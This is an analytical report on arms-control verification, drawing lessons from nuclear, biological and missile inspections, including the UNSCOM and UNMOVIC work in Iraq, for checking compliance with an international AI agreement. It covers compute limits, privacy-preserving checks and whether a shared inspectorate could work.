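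Coe and Vaynman illustrate the difference with two possible nuclear bans. Inspectors could check a ban on producing fissile material at a few large plants, which make the material slowly. To check a ban on turning existing material into weapons, they might have to visit many military bases, where they would see much more that the host wanted to hide.

The historical evidence covers Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Between the wars, Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to keep Germany weaker. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which governments could monitor through espionage.

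The Iraqi case is less clear. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. That explanation fits the late 1990s better than the years before 1995, when Iraq was still concealing its biological program.

The model also assumes that monitors sometimes miss cheating but never raise a false alarm, which is unrealistic for a large reprocessing plant or for power sensors on 100,000 chips. If an honest state might be punished by mistake, it has less reason to comply, so deals should be harder to sustain than in the model.

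### Four combinations of dual use

Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, because they have to tell them apart. If the technology is also widely used, each inspection may expose more unrelated secrets, which reduces the access a state will accept.

They judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how people make and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it to military use. They judge integration by how many uses the technology has and how cheaply people can adopt it.

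*Dual Use Deception* covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. Some changed over time, so the authors split them into periods, which gives 29 cases:

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | States agreed limits on long-range rockets after 1970 and on early space weapons |
| Low | Low | 6 | States agreed limits on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not on early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
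| High | High | 16 | States agreed limits on many conventional weapons, usually with restricted inspections or none |
| Low | High | 5 | States agreed no limits on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or later space weapons, but did ban biological weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone".

The best evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators wanted extensive inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos and launching larger, visibly different rockets into space. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on missile limits.

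Space technology became harder to verify. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites, and American officials thought their intelligence agencies could tell Soviet satellites from orbiting weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Poor relations alone cannot explain why the talks stalled, because the same two governments were completing a missile treaty, SALT II, at the time.

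However, better monitoring from outside a country may also explain the missile case. Coe and Vaynman use the same negotiations to show its effect, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets mattered independently of better satellites. These claims could both be true, since satellites are more useful when the things they photograph look different from one another.

The five cases are also weaker evidence for the dead zone than they appear. The study counts motor vehicles as strong support, although it lists no talks on limiting them. States considered limits on the other four technologies, but reached agreement on one and failed to on three.

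Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology determines everything. In the later book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible (New Books Network, 2026).

### Why states accepted nuclear inspections

Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology low on distinguishability. Inspectors can easily identify plutonium, but that doesn't show what its owner plans to do with it. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of a plutonium weapons program as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program."

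States could nevertheless accept intrusive inspections because nuclear technology has few uses. Militaries use it mainly for deterrence and civilians mainly for electricity, and both usually keep it separate from other activities. An inspector who sees everything in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries.

In 1967, while negotiating how inspectors would verify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from the nuclear industry, but they didn't mention wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in inspections, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

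Other scholars emphasize that the superpowers pressed weaker states to join the treaty. Pressure may explain why some governments signed, but they would probably have resisted much harder if inspections had exposed the rest of their armed forces. The nuclear precedent is therefore weaker for AI than it looks, because states accepted intrusive inspections of an isolated industry, whereas AI companies sell their models to businesses of almost every kind.

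### Biotechnology and the 1972 ban

Vaynman and Volpe divide biotechnology into two periods and rate the first, from 1915 to 1953, low on both distinguishability and integration. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 fits their theory because governments agreed to ban only the use of biological weapons, which is easier to observe than research or production.

The paper begins the second period in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. Military uses remained narrow, but civilian uses spread through medicine and industry, so the paper puts biotechnology in the dead zone. The theory predicts that agreements there are nearly impossible, yet governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

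Vaynman and Volpe say this case gives their theory only "moderate" support. They point out that the United States had already decided to end its biological weapons program and saw little military benefit in such weapons. American officials assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. The drafters left out inspections partly because the Soviets would have found them too intrusive.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needs little monitoring if cheating seems to offer almost no gain (a small G). The United States underestimated what the Soviet Union thought it could gain by violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet weapons program grew after the treaty was signed. Governments are unlikely to assume that cheating on an AI deal would gain little, because many of them expect advanced AI to be valuable.

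Starting the second period in 1953 is also questionable. Vaynman and Volpe themselves say that civilian uses multiplied only after 1973, when scientists learned to modify genes. If the second period began then, the 1972 ban would fall in the first period and belong with nuclear technology, for which the theory predicts narrow agreements or intrusive inspections. The ban was broad and had no inspections, so it doesn't fit well in either period.

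Chemical technology raises another problem, because the study gives it the same ratings as modern biotechnology but puts it in a different category. Vaynman and Volpe explain that by the 1990s the chemical industry was mature, heavily regulated and less worried about its secrets, so governments could persuade it to accept inspections. Biotechnology companies had more to protect and opposed inspections. This explanation is plausible, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the two cases partly by how the negotiations went, so the cases can't independently test the theory.

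The theory is more convincing about what happened after 1972. Biotechnology spread, companies resisted visits, and the draft protocol failed. The theory seems better at predicting whether states will accept inspections than whether they will sign a ban.

### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any differences hidden in the code, so inspectors would need to see how the systems work. States would refuse because the same algorithms might support many other weapons and products. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, although others would then discover a violation only after it had done damage.

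They state this forecast more confidently than their data justify. The appendix rates semiconductors and high-performance computers low on distinguishability and high on integration, which would put both in the dead zone. But it excludes them from the 29 cases because they are components or means of production, not weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe had good reason not to count these technologies as failures. States had never seriously considered limiting them, largely because they had little to gain from doing so, and counting them would have made the theory look stronger than it was. We therefore can't learn from the study what would happen if governments did want to limit AI chips.

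The forecast also concerns military uses of AI, but many proposals would limit computing regardless of its purpose. If a treaty capped every training run at the same number of FLOP, inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for a hospital or an army. They would still have to tell permitted runs from prohibited ones, but a very large run is easier to recognize than a military one.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, similarly argues that a training cluster with thousands of advanced chips is a visible industrial installation. Hickey also considers compute the most promising model input for distinguishing civilian from military uses, though the same chips can simulate the climate or a war.

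If the rule is about size, large clusters may belong with technologies that are easy to distinguish but widely used. States have often managed to limit such technologies, usually by restricting inspections or relying on intelligence.

High integration remains a serious obstacle because one cluster may serve researchers, customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley warns that someone checking a training limit could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national security work. A government could move its secret work to separate sites, but its rival would then most want to inspect those sites.

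### How better monitoring can reveal more secrets

Vaynman (2021) argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that new technology doesn't always make agreements easier, although it should make inspections less intrusive because a sensor can replace a person walking around a building. Daley applies the point to AI, which can help monitors detect a prohibited training run but also extract secrets from the same data.

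Daley considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size. Each report from the chips might reveal little, but a long series could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of broken or idle chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine this data with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A government also has to worry about what a rival's future AI systems might learn from data it hands over today.

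A government that fears these discoveries shares less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians who oppose the agreement can then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley argues that better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Politics affects how much checking governments consider adequate, as it did in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

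Daley's argument is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show that the harm will usually outweigh the benefit. According to Coe and Vaynman, better monitoring from outside helped make the missile agreements of the 1970s possible. Unlike many proposed checks on AI, however, that monitoring didn't require the Soviet Union to hand over data.

Daley's main recommendation is that governments design each check for "filterability", which means that inspectors receive the evidence they need without the secrets around it, and the inspected state can confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. Independent teams would test how much the system leaks over many uses. Daley says that whether this could work for advanced AI against a hostile state is conjecture.

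### Checks that disclose only the result

A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors used a neutron detector as a narrow physical check to tell them apart. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent instrument for detecting a dangerous system before it does harm.

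Researchers are trying to have a computer program do the inspection instead of a person. Harack (2026), of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains in *AI Verification* that both sides could examine the program in advance, run it on secret data and see only the answer. A human inspector would remember what they saw, but both sides can check that a program neither stores nor sends anything unnecessary. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the approach with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, using data that each party wanted to keep private.

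Harack thinks existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. For greater security, Harack describes a system from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). The inspected state's hardware would record fingerprints of its computations, as in Shavit's proposal. The state would later bring the matching data to a neutral data center, like the one Baker and colleagues propose, where an agreed program would test the data and release only the result.

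The inspectors' test may have to stay secret too. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons could itself contain dangerous information, and a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

The fingerprints are useful only if they cover everything the cluster does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks, but the design is still schematic.

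Cryptography alone might reduce the need for a neutral data center. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could in principle show that a run stayed below a limit while hiding the model and its data, but current methods involve compromises. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that reduces the computation needed to prove that a model produced an answer, but the method reveals some information about the model.

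*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) identifies a more basic difficulty. An ideal check would be much quicker than the original computation and reveal nothing, but researchers have proved limits on quick checking for computations that consult an outside source, even when privacy isn't required.

These methods would reduce the trade-off but not remove it. Someone still has to confirm that the hardware is genuine and that no other chips are doing the secret work, which may mean entering the building. A protocol also can't stop intelligence agencies from combining its results with what they already know. The methods are most useful for checking declared training runs, where the evidence inspectors need is mixed with a developer's most valuable secrets.

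### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe's forecast treats AI as one technology, but chips, training runs and weights present different problems.

Chips are the closest to fissile material. Inspectors can count them without learning what the chips compute, which limits the secrets at risk. Chips differ from plutonium mainly in how widely the economy uses them, so governments may allow less access to data centers than to nuclear plants. That forecast looks too pessimistic for a simple count of chips at large sites.

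Training runs are harder to classify, because inspectors must learn something about the computation to know whether it broke a rule. Whether states would accept this probably depends on how well checks that reveal only a result work against a determined government.

Model weights resemble modern biology, but they may be even harder to control in one respect, because armies have found few uses for biological weapons and are already finding many for AI models. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems justified for weights.

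## Inspectorates that have covered several kinds of weapon

Iraq is a precedent for inspecting several kinds of weapon at once. Bomb material, bacteria and computers need very different checks, which may favor separate inspectorates, but after the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. International inspectors covered all four until 2003, with a gap of four years.

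### How the Security Council divided the work

The Security Council created UNSCOM for the biological, chemical and missile work. It gave the nuclear work to the director general of the IAEA, who set up an Action Team outside the agency's safeguards department. UNSCOM handled logistics for both and dealt with the intelligence agencies that supplied information. It also decided which undeclared sites inspectors could enter, even when the suspected activity was nuclear.

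Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, explains this arrangement in SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team*. The Security Council doubted that the IAEA, which answers to a Board of Governors and a General Conference, could adapt to an operation this coercive. It also expected inspectors to find weapon designs, which lay outside the agency's usual work on nuclear fuel and might help other states build a bomb. Finally, it wanted to keep control over decisions to enter undeclared sites, because these affected Iraq's sovereignty. Of these reasons, only the concern about weapon designs had much to do with nuclear technology.

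UNSCOM's specialists mostly kept to their own fields. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, describes teams from different fields arriving at the same site at the same time. Some inspectors thought they were the first to visit a site, then learned that colleagues from another field inspected it regularly.

The fields also competed for resources. In its early years UNSCOM concentrated on missiles and chemical weapons, because Iraq had declared stocks that UNSCOM could destroy. According to *After Non-Detection, What?* (Friend 2003), it eliminated more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tons of chemical agent. It put less effort into biology, where it had little more than suspicions until 1995. Managers of any combined inspectorate would be similarly tempted to put their staff where results come fastest. A separate biological inspectorate would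 have worked only on biology, though it might not have found Iraq's biological weapons program any sooner.

Trade monitoring worked well for every kind of weapon. From 1996, a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA collected reports of dual-use sales from both Iraq and its suppliers. Inspectors checked the equipment when it arrived and again after Iraq had installed it. Iraq welcomed the system because it allowed some imports of equipment for legitimate purposes.

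### Mixed teams and linked databases

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British airstrikes, and Iraq refused to let it return. A panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended a more independent and better integrated inspectorate. The Security Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999, and Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became its chairman. Iraq kept the new inspectors out for almost three years, which gave them time to train.

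UNMOVIC mixed specialties mainly because Iraq's weapons programs had shared people, factories and suppliers. A team that looked only for evidence in its own field could easily miss something important to another team. About 30 facilities had contributed to the biological program, and several had also worked on missiles or chemical weapons. Iraq had made many of its chemical munitions by slightly modifying conventional ones, so inspectors had to understand ordinary shells and bombs as well as chemistry.

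UNMOVIC added a multidisciplinary unit to its biological, chemical and missile units. According to Rosenberg's *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (2004), the new unit included engineers and specialists in munitions and customs. It inspected sites that did not belong to a single field, such as munitions depots, warehouses and the offices of trading agencies. The other units also often borrowed members from one another. Rosenberg reports that mixed teams sometimes made unexpected discoveries, but gives no examples.

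UNMOVIC and the IAEA shared a headquarters in Baghdad, lent each other inspectors and carried out some inspections together. They also linked their databases so that analysts could look for patterns across fields. UNMOVIC provided transport and other support, but the IAEA team remained separate and drew its own conclusions.

This approach had drawbacks. To understand how Iraq had made chemical shells, inspectors wanted access to every factory that made conventional arms, and Iraq accused them of exceeding their mandate. UNMOVIC admits that inspectors did not always agree on which sites were relevant. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies here, because the links between programs gave inspectors a good reason to visit places where they would also learn about Iraq's conventional defenses.

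Mixed teams still needed specialists. Few people have produced biological or chemical agents in bulk, and most of them come from a handful of countries. A missile engineer can't replace an expert on fermenters. UNMOVIC dealt with this by keeping a roster of trained experts from more than 50 countries, who stayed in their normal jobs until it called them.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Under threat of war, Iraq admitted the inspectors in November 2002. Trevor Findlay, who directed a treaty compliance center at Carleton University, reports in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* that UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days. Inspectors had never visited 88 of those sites before.

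| UNMOVIC team | Inspections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | 219 | 30% |
| Biological | 205 | 28% |
| Chemical | 161 | 22% |
| Multidisciplinary | 146 | 20% |

The IAEA carried out another 237 inspections at 148 sites, 27 of them new. So even in an organization designed to integrate the fields, single-field teams did four fifths of the inspections. The fields were more integrated in their support, with shared planning, training, aircraft, satellite images and records. Aircraft rental alone accounted for a quarter of the roughly $80 million that UNMOVIC spent that year.

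Iraq never refused UNMOVIC entry to a site, but it delayed permission for surveillance flights and made it difficult to interview scientists without an official present. UNMOVIC also ran out of time. It had inspected only seven sites in the southern third of the country when it withdrew in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

### Why some files closed and others stayed open

The inspectors were much surer of their conclusions in some fields than in others. The IAEA had essentially closed the nuclear file by the time of the invasion. UNMOVIC had found missiles that exceeded the range limit and was supervising their destruction. It judged that the chemical program had ended and that Iraq had destroyed all but a few of its chemical shells. It found no biological weapons or facilities but could not settle all its questions about the old program. Blix listed at least 100 questions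 Iraq had not answered, many about anthrax and the nerve agent VX.

In *Lecture at the fourth training course for future staff of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2001) said that the nuclear file had been in the best shape even in 1998. He was partly judging his own work, since he had run the IAEA for most of the inspection period up to then. But the IAEA had mapped the program, moved the fissile material to Russia and supervised the destruction of the equipment, so little remained in dispute.

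The Iraq inspections are about as close as history comes to a controlled comparison. Inspectors faced the same government with similar powers, yet reached different levels of confidence about different kinds of weapon. Some of the difference came from what they were inspecting. They could weigh Iraq's uranium and measure how far a missile flew, but they could not work out how much anthrax Iraq had grown and then poured away.

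Iraq also made the accounting harder by secretly destroying many weapons in 1991, along with the documents that would have shown what it had destroyed. Inspectors couldn't account for all of its VX, even though VX does not multiply as bacteria do. A material balance is of little use for anything being verified if the owner destroys both the stock and the records without a witness.

UNMOVIC came closest to accusing Iraq over anthrax. In June 2003 Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* that inspectors had strong indications that Iraq had not destroyed all its anthrax in 1991. He reviewed the evidence with UNMOVIC's scientists, decided that it was not compelling, and did not report that the anthrax existed. He had also warned governments not to treat "not accounted for" as "existing".

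After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the missing weapons with 1,400 specialists and almost free access to the country, but it did not overturn the inspectors' main findings. Rosenberg describes a letter as further evidence. The Iraqi official in charge of dealing with inspectors wrote it to Saddam Hussein's son Qusay just after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, and listed everything Iraq was still concealing. UNSCOM found and destroyed every item on the list by 1998. The letter also confirmed that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991.

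The nuclear conclusion was right, and the unresolved biological questions were about weapons that no longer existed. A single body giving one overall verdict on Iraq would have had to call the whole case uncertain, even though the nuclear answer was fairly clear. Blix complained in the same interview that people discuss weapons of mass destruction as if they were one thing. An inspectorate that covers several fields should at least report on each separately.

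### Why Iraq is a weak precedent

Iraq accepted inspections because it had lost a war, could not freely sell its oil and later faced a second invasion. The Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time. Friend notes that UNSCOM's powers far exceeded those of any treaty body, and UNMOVIC considers those powers unlikely to be a model for future inspections.

Even these powers depended on agreement among the Council's five permanent members. Iraq cooperated less when they were divided, and UNMOVIC lists their unity as the first requirement for effective inspections. Each permanent member can also veto any inspection of itself or its allies. The Council could therefore impose a combined inspectorate on a country like Iraq, but the most powerful states would have to accept one voluntarily.

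UNSCOM also had trouble showing that it was independent. Governments, most of them Western, lent it nearly all of its staff and paid their salaries. They also provided its satellite images and a U-2 spy plane. Iraq had its own reasons to complain about the inspectors, but its accusation that they were spying had some basis. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

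UNMOVIC tried to avoid the problem by using 0.8% of the revenue from Iraq's permitted oil sales to hire its own staff and buy its own satellite images. It accepted intelligence from governments but gave none in return. This protected its reputation, though UNMOVIC concedes that some governments may have shared less as a result. A combined inspectorate probably needs such rules even more than a specialized one, because its staff see more of a country's industry and armed forces.

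Inspections go much more smoothly when a state wants to prove that it has disarmed. South Africa and Libya admitted to past weapons programs and invited inspectors, and other governments accepted their declarations. UNMOVIC contrasts these cases with Iraq, which had to prove that it had no such weapons left after years of lying about them.

### The Western European Union's agency

An older inspectorate had an equally broad remit on paper. In 1954 West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, which helped persuade its neighbors to let it rearm. The Western European Union (WEU), a defense pact of seven countries, set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments the next year. The agency was to check that West Germany kept its promise and monitor limits on heavy weapons across the members' territory on the European mainland.

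The inspectorate was small. According to WEU's *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (1971), it had about 50 staff, some 20 of them experts, and carried out about 850 inspections in 15 years. Member states filled in a questionnaire about their weapons each year. Teams of three then visited depots, military units and factories, always with advance notice, and compared what they found with the answers.

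The agency's work varied greatly from field to field:

- It did no atomic inspections. It had no nuclear weapons specialists in 1962, according to Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament. Six years later a minister confirmed in Hansard (1968) that it still did no atomic work, and pointed out that West Germany's nuclear activities were under the safeguards of Euratom, the European atomic energy organization.
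- Biological weapons were also still outside its controls at the end of 1971, according to WEU (1972).
- It began with chemical weapons only after May 1960, when the pact's governing council extended some provisional checks to them in WEU's *Third Directive to the Director of the Agency* (1960).
- It inspected missiles and conventional weapons regularly. Hansard (1963) records 22 inspections in West Germany in 1962, six of them at missile depots or missile units.

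The broad remit may have created false confidence. In June 1959 a British minister told Parliament that the agency's work in 1958 had shown that West Germany was keeping its promises on chemical and biological weapons (Hansard (1959)). The basis for this assurance is unclear, since the council had not yet authorized the chemical checks and the agency did not gain control over biological weapons in the years these records cover.

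The obstacles were largely political. Raflik writes in *Arms control* that France refused to put its nuclear weapons under the agency's supervision, and that Britain kept inspectors out of its depots on the mainland by calling them NATO facilities. Inspectors also could not make surprise visits to factories until every member had ratified a convention protecting private companies. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1959), a Conservative member of Parliament complained that no country had ratified it two years after signing. The agency was still waiting for the last ratifications in 1971.

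Although the agency covered much less than its founders had promised, Raflik credits it with helping to restore trust between France and West Germany. But the agency is poor evidence that one inspectorate can handle very different weapons, because it never tried to inspect two of the three kinds that West Germany had renounced.

### Proposals for a permanent UN inspectorate

After the invasion of Iraq, UNMOVIC had trained inspectors but nowhere to send them. It later had 60 staff in New York, a roster of 383 experts, arrangements with 11 laboratories and a budget of about $12 million a year. Several of the people who knew it best wanted to make it permanent.

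Findlay (2004), in *Preserving UNMOVIC*, considered moving UNMOVIC's work into the UN's disarmament department, giving UNMOVIC a wider mandate, or creating a new organization. Findlay preferred to keep UNMOVIC under the Security Council. Its budget would have depended on General Assembly committees if it had been inside the UN Secretariat, and some governments there might have cut it for fear of being inspected themselves. Findlay suggested funding UNMOVIC through an endowment from wealthy governments and private foundations instead.

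Estimates of its size differed widely. Rosenberg thought 30 to 35 inspectors and technical experts would be enough, with fewer than 20 support staff and a roster for emergencies. Ron Cleminson, a Canadian commissioner of UNMOVIC, proposed a core staff of 276. Findlay also favored a small core, mainly because governments were unlikely to pay for a large one indefinitely.

Supporters of a standing inspectorate argued that it would still be a bargain. Cleminson (2007), in *International Verification of WMD Proliferation*, estimated that the international effort in Iraq had cost almost $1 billion over 15 years, and that the Iraq Survey Group had spent about as much in 18 months. The comparison is a little unfair, because the survey group worked in a war zone. But UNMOVIC's roster let the UN keep hundreds of inspectors available without paying them full-time salaries.

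An international commission led by Blix made a narrower recommendation in 2006. As Cleminson reports, the commission wanted the UN secretary-general to have a regularly updated roster of experts and advice from a specialist unit modeled on UNMOVIC. It also pointed out that the Security Council had nobody to send if the Council ordered inspections of biological weapons or missiles.

None of these plans would have merged the existing inspectorates. Findlay wrote in the article for the Arms Control Association that even the most ambitious version, a permanent body for all weapons of mass destruction, should complement the IAEA and the OPCW rather than replace them. That body would have covered biology and missiles and kept just enough nuclear and chemical expertise to work with those agencies. Ekéus would have divided the work by task instead, making the IAEA responsible for nuclear material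 and the new body responsible for weapons and their production.

Cooperation would have raised legal questions that nobody had faced in Iraq. Rosenberg expected that the OPCW's member states would have to approve any mission outside their own treaty. The two organizations would also have to agree on who paid, who made decisions and who saw the results. France was concerned that training inspectors from many countries might spread knowledge of how to make the weapons.

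The 150-kilometer limit on missile range applied only to Iraq, and no general treaty sets a limit for other countries. A permanent inspectorate would have known how to inspect missiles but would usually have had no rule to enforce.

The UN also asked government experts to study its role in verification three times, in 1990, 1995 and 2006, each time under a Canadian chair. The 1990 group recommended modest steps, such as a UN data bank on verification and more contact between experts, and did not call for a general inspectorate. Cleminson considers the studies strong on concepts but weak on practical experience. That weakness is understandable in the 1990 study, which was done before inspectors went to Iraq, but harder to excuse in the later two. Cleminson also says that partisan disputes hampered the third study and delayed its presentation to the General Assembly.

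### Why UNMOVIC closed

The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate on June 29, 2007, by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. The United States and Britain had proposed the resolution. Russia objected that the inspectors had never been allowed to finish their work and certify that Iraq had disarmed.

The United States had wanted to close UNMOVIC for years and had kept it out of Iraq since the invasion. Iraq's new government also wanted to end the inspections, which it was still paying for with its oil money. France and Russia had wanted to preserve UNMOVIC's expertise in some form, as had Britain in 2004, but none of them was willing to block the closure.

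The decision was therefore political. UNMOVIC's biologists, chemists and missile engineers had worked together well enough, and the dispute was about Iraq and American policy rather than whether these specialists belonged in one organization. Technical differences may still have mattered indirectly, because a permanent UNMOVIC would have been most useful in biology, where the United States had argued in 2001 that inspections could not catch a determined cheat.

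The UN secretary-general can still investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, with experts whom governments nominate. In 2013 one such team, with members from the OPCW and the World Health Organization, confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. Its leader, the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, had been an UNSCOM inspector.

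## Which verification tasks one body could share

Some of a verification agency's work depends little on what its inspectors are looking for. The same pilot can fly a team to a reactor or a vaccine plant, but a chemist who measures plutonium can't judge whether a fermenter is suspiciously large. Whether a common verification body could share a task depends on what staff would have to do differently if they were verifying something else.

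| Task | What one office could do for all three domains | What would change with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | Buy images and track changes at a site | The signs analysts look for |
| Trade records | Collect customs data and match buyers with sellers | The goods to watch, and how much is too much |
| Statistical sampling | Pick random samples of anything countable | It works for cans and chips, not for cultures or copied files |
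| Seals and custody records | Make seals, check them and log transfers | What inspectors can recover after a seal breaks |
| Confidential data | Vet staff, encrypt files and record who opens them | Which secrets are at stake |
| Inspectors' legal status | Negotiate visas, immunity and the right to bring equipment | Very little |
| Logistics | Arrange flights, vehicles and interpreters | Shielding for some samples, cold storage for others |
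| Disputed findings | Set deadlines and hear the state's reply | How fast the deadlines must be, and who can judge the evidence |
| Measurement and laboratories | Almost nothing | Instruments, samples and safety rules |
| Detection goals and inspection frequency | Publish and review them | The amount that matters and the time available |
| Expert judgment | Teach interviewing and report writing | Most of the expertise |
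| Standard for a violation | Agree on the format of a report | What counts as proof |

### Where sharing gets difficult

Even the tasks near the top of the table need some specialist work. Krawec reviewed 24 of the IAEA's verification tools and found that many rely on measuring nuclear material, but several do not. One of the exceptions is a database of public information. Twice a day, software adds news reports, scientific papers and company announcements to it and tags each by country, facility and stage of nuclear fuel production. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries for their assigned countries. A biological or AI version could use the same software with different keywords.

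The workshop that makes the IAEA's seals for nuclear facilities could also make seals for server racks. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at these facilities, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. A seal on a laboratory freezer is less useful, because someone may have taken a few cells before inspectors attached it.

A common body could use the same encryption for all its files, but it would need separate databases because the rules on who may read them conflict. MIRI's draft treaty would require the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. The IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential, and few governments would want their nuclear or pharmaceutical records in a system that followed MIRI's rule. The need for separate databases has more to do with American and Chinese distrust than with chips.

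A shared body would also struggle to recruit AI inspectors. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The body would have to pay its AI inspectors several times as much as its other inspectors, or hire people the AI companies did not want.

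### One tip, three kinds of site

Suppose an electrician tells an agency that a windowless building on an industrial estate houses a secret government project. The building might be a uranium enrichment plant, a biological weapons plant or a data center with 5,000 H100s.

The agency would begin the same way in each case. Staff would record the tip and protect the electrician's identity, then check whether the state had declared the building. They would look through old satellite images to see when it was built, search trade records for deliveries and ask other governments what they knew. The IAEA already depends heavily on other governments' help. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the IAEA looks for secret sites by combining voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies with its own limited information.

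The clues would already differ at this stage. The data center would need about 7 megawatts of power and a lot of cooling equipment, an enrichment plant might need little power, and a biological plant might look like a brewery.

Next, the agency would ask the state for an explanation and, if the answer was unconvincing, ask for access. Inspectors' legal right to enter varies today. If the state has an additional protocol, the IAEA can usually visit within 24 hours. Without one, it has to request a special inspection. Baker says these are much less common because they are politically harder to request. No inspector has a right to enter a suspected biological site. For the comparison, assume that the agency can enter all three buildings.

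Delay would matter most at the data center. The MIRI draft gives a state five days to clarify a concern, half the time allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and another 24 hours to open a site after the draft's Executive Council orders a challenge inspection. But 5,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in just under six days, so a government that used all its time could finish the run before inspectors entered. The agency would do better to request an inspection immediately, which the draft also permits.

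Once inside, the teams would need different skills. Nuclear inspectors would wipe surfaces for uranium particles and measure any material they found. Biologists would also take samples, but would spend much of their time checking whether the equipment, batch records and staff fit the building's supposed purpose. AI inspectors would count the chips, verify each one's identity, and copy the power records and logs before anyone could delete them.

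A simple calculation shows how much each team could learn. Suppose the tip makes a violation as likely as not. Let a be the chance that inspectors find incriminating evidence if there was a violation, and f the chance that they find similar evidence at an innocent site. Then:

chance of a violation if they find evidence = a ÷ (a + f)

chance of a violation if they find none = (1 − a) ÷ ((1 − a) + (1 − f))

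The values of a and f below are invented, but they reflect the differences between the objects.

| Question | a | f | If they find evidence | If they find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone enrich uranium here? | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Did anyone make biological weapons here? | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Did the building hold unregistered AI chips? | 90% | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| Did the chips carry out a prohibited run? | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

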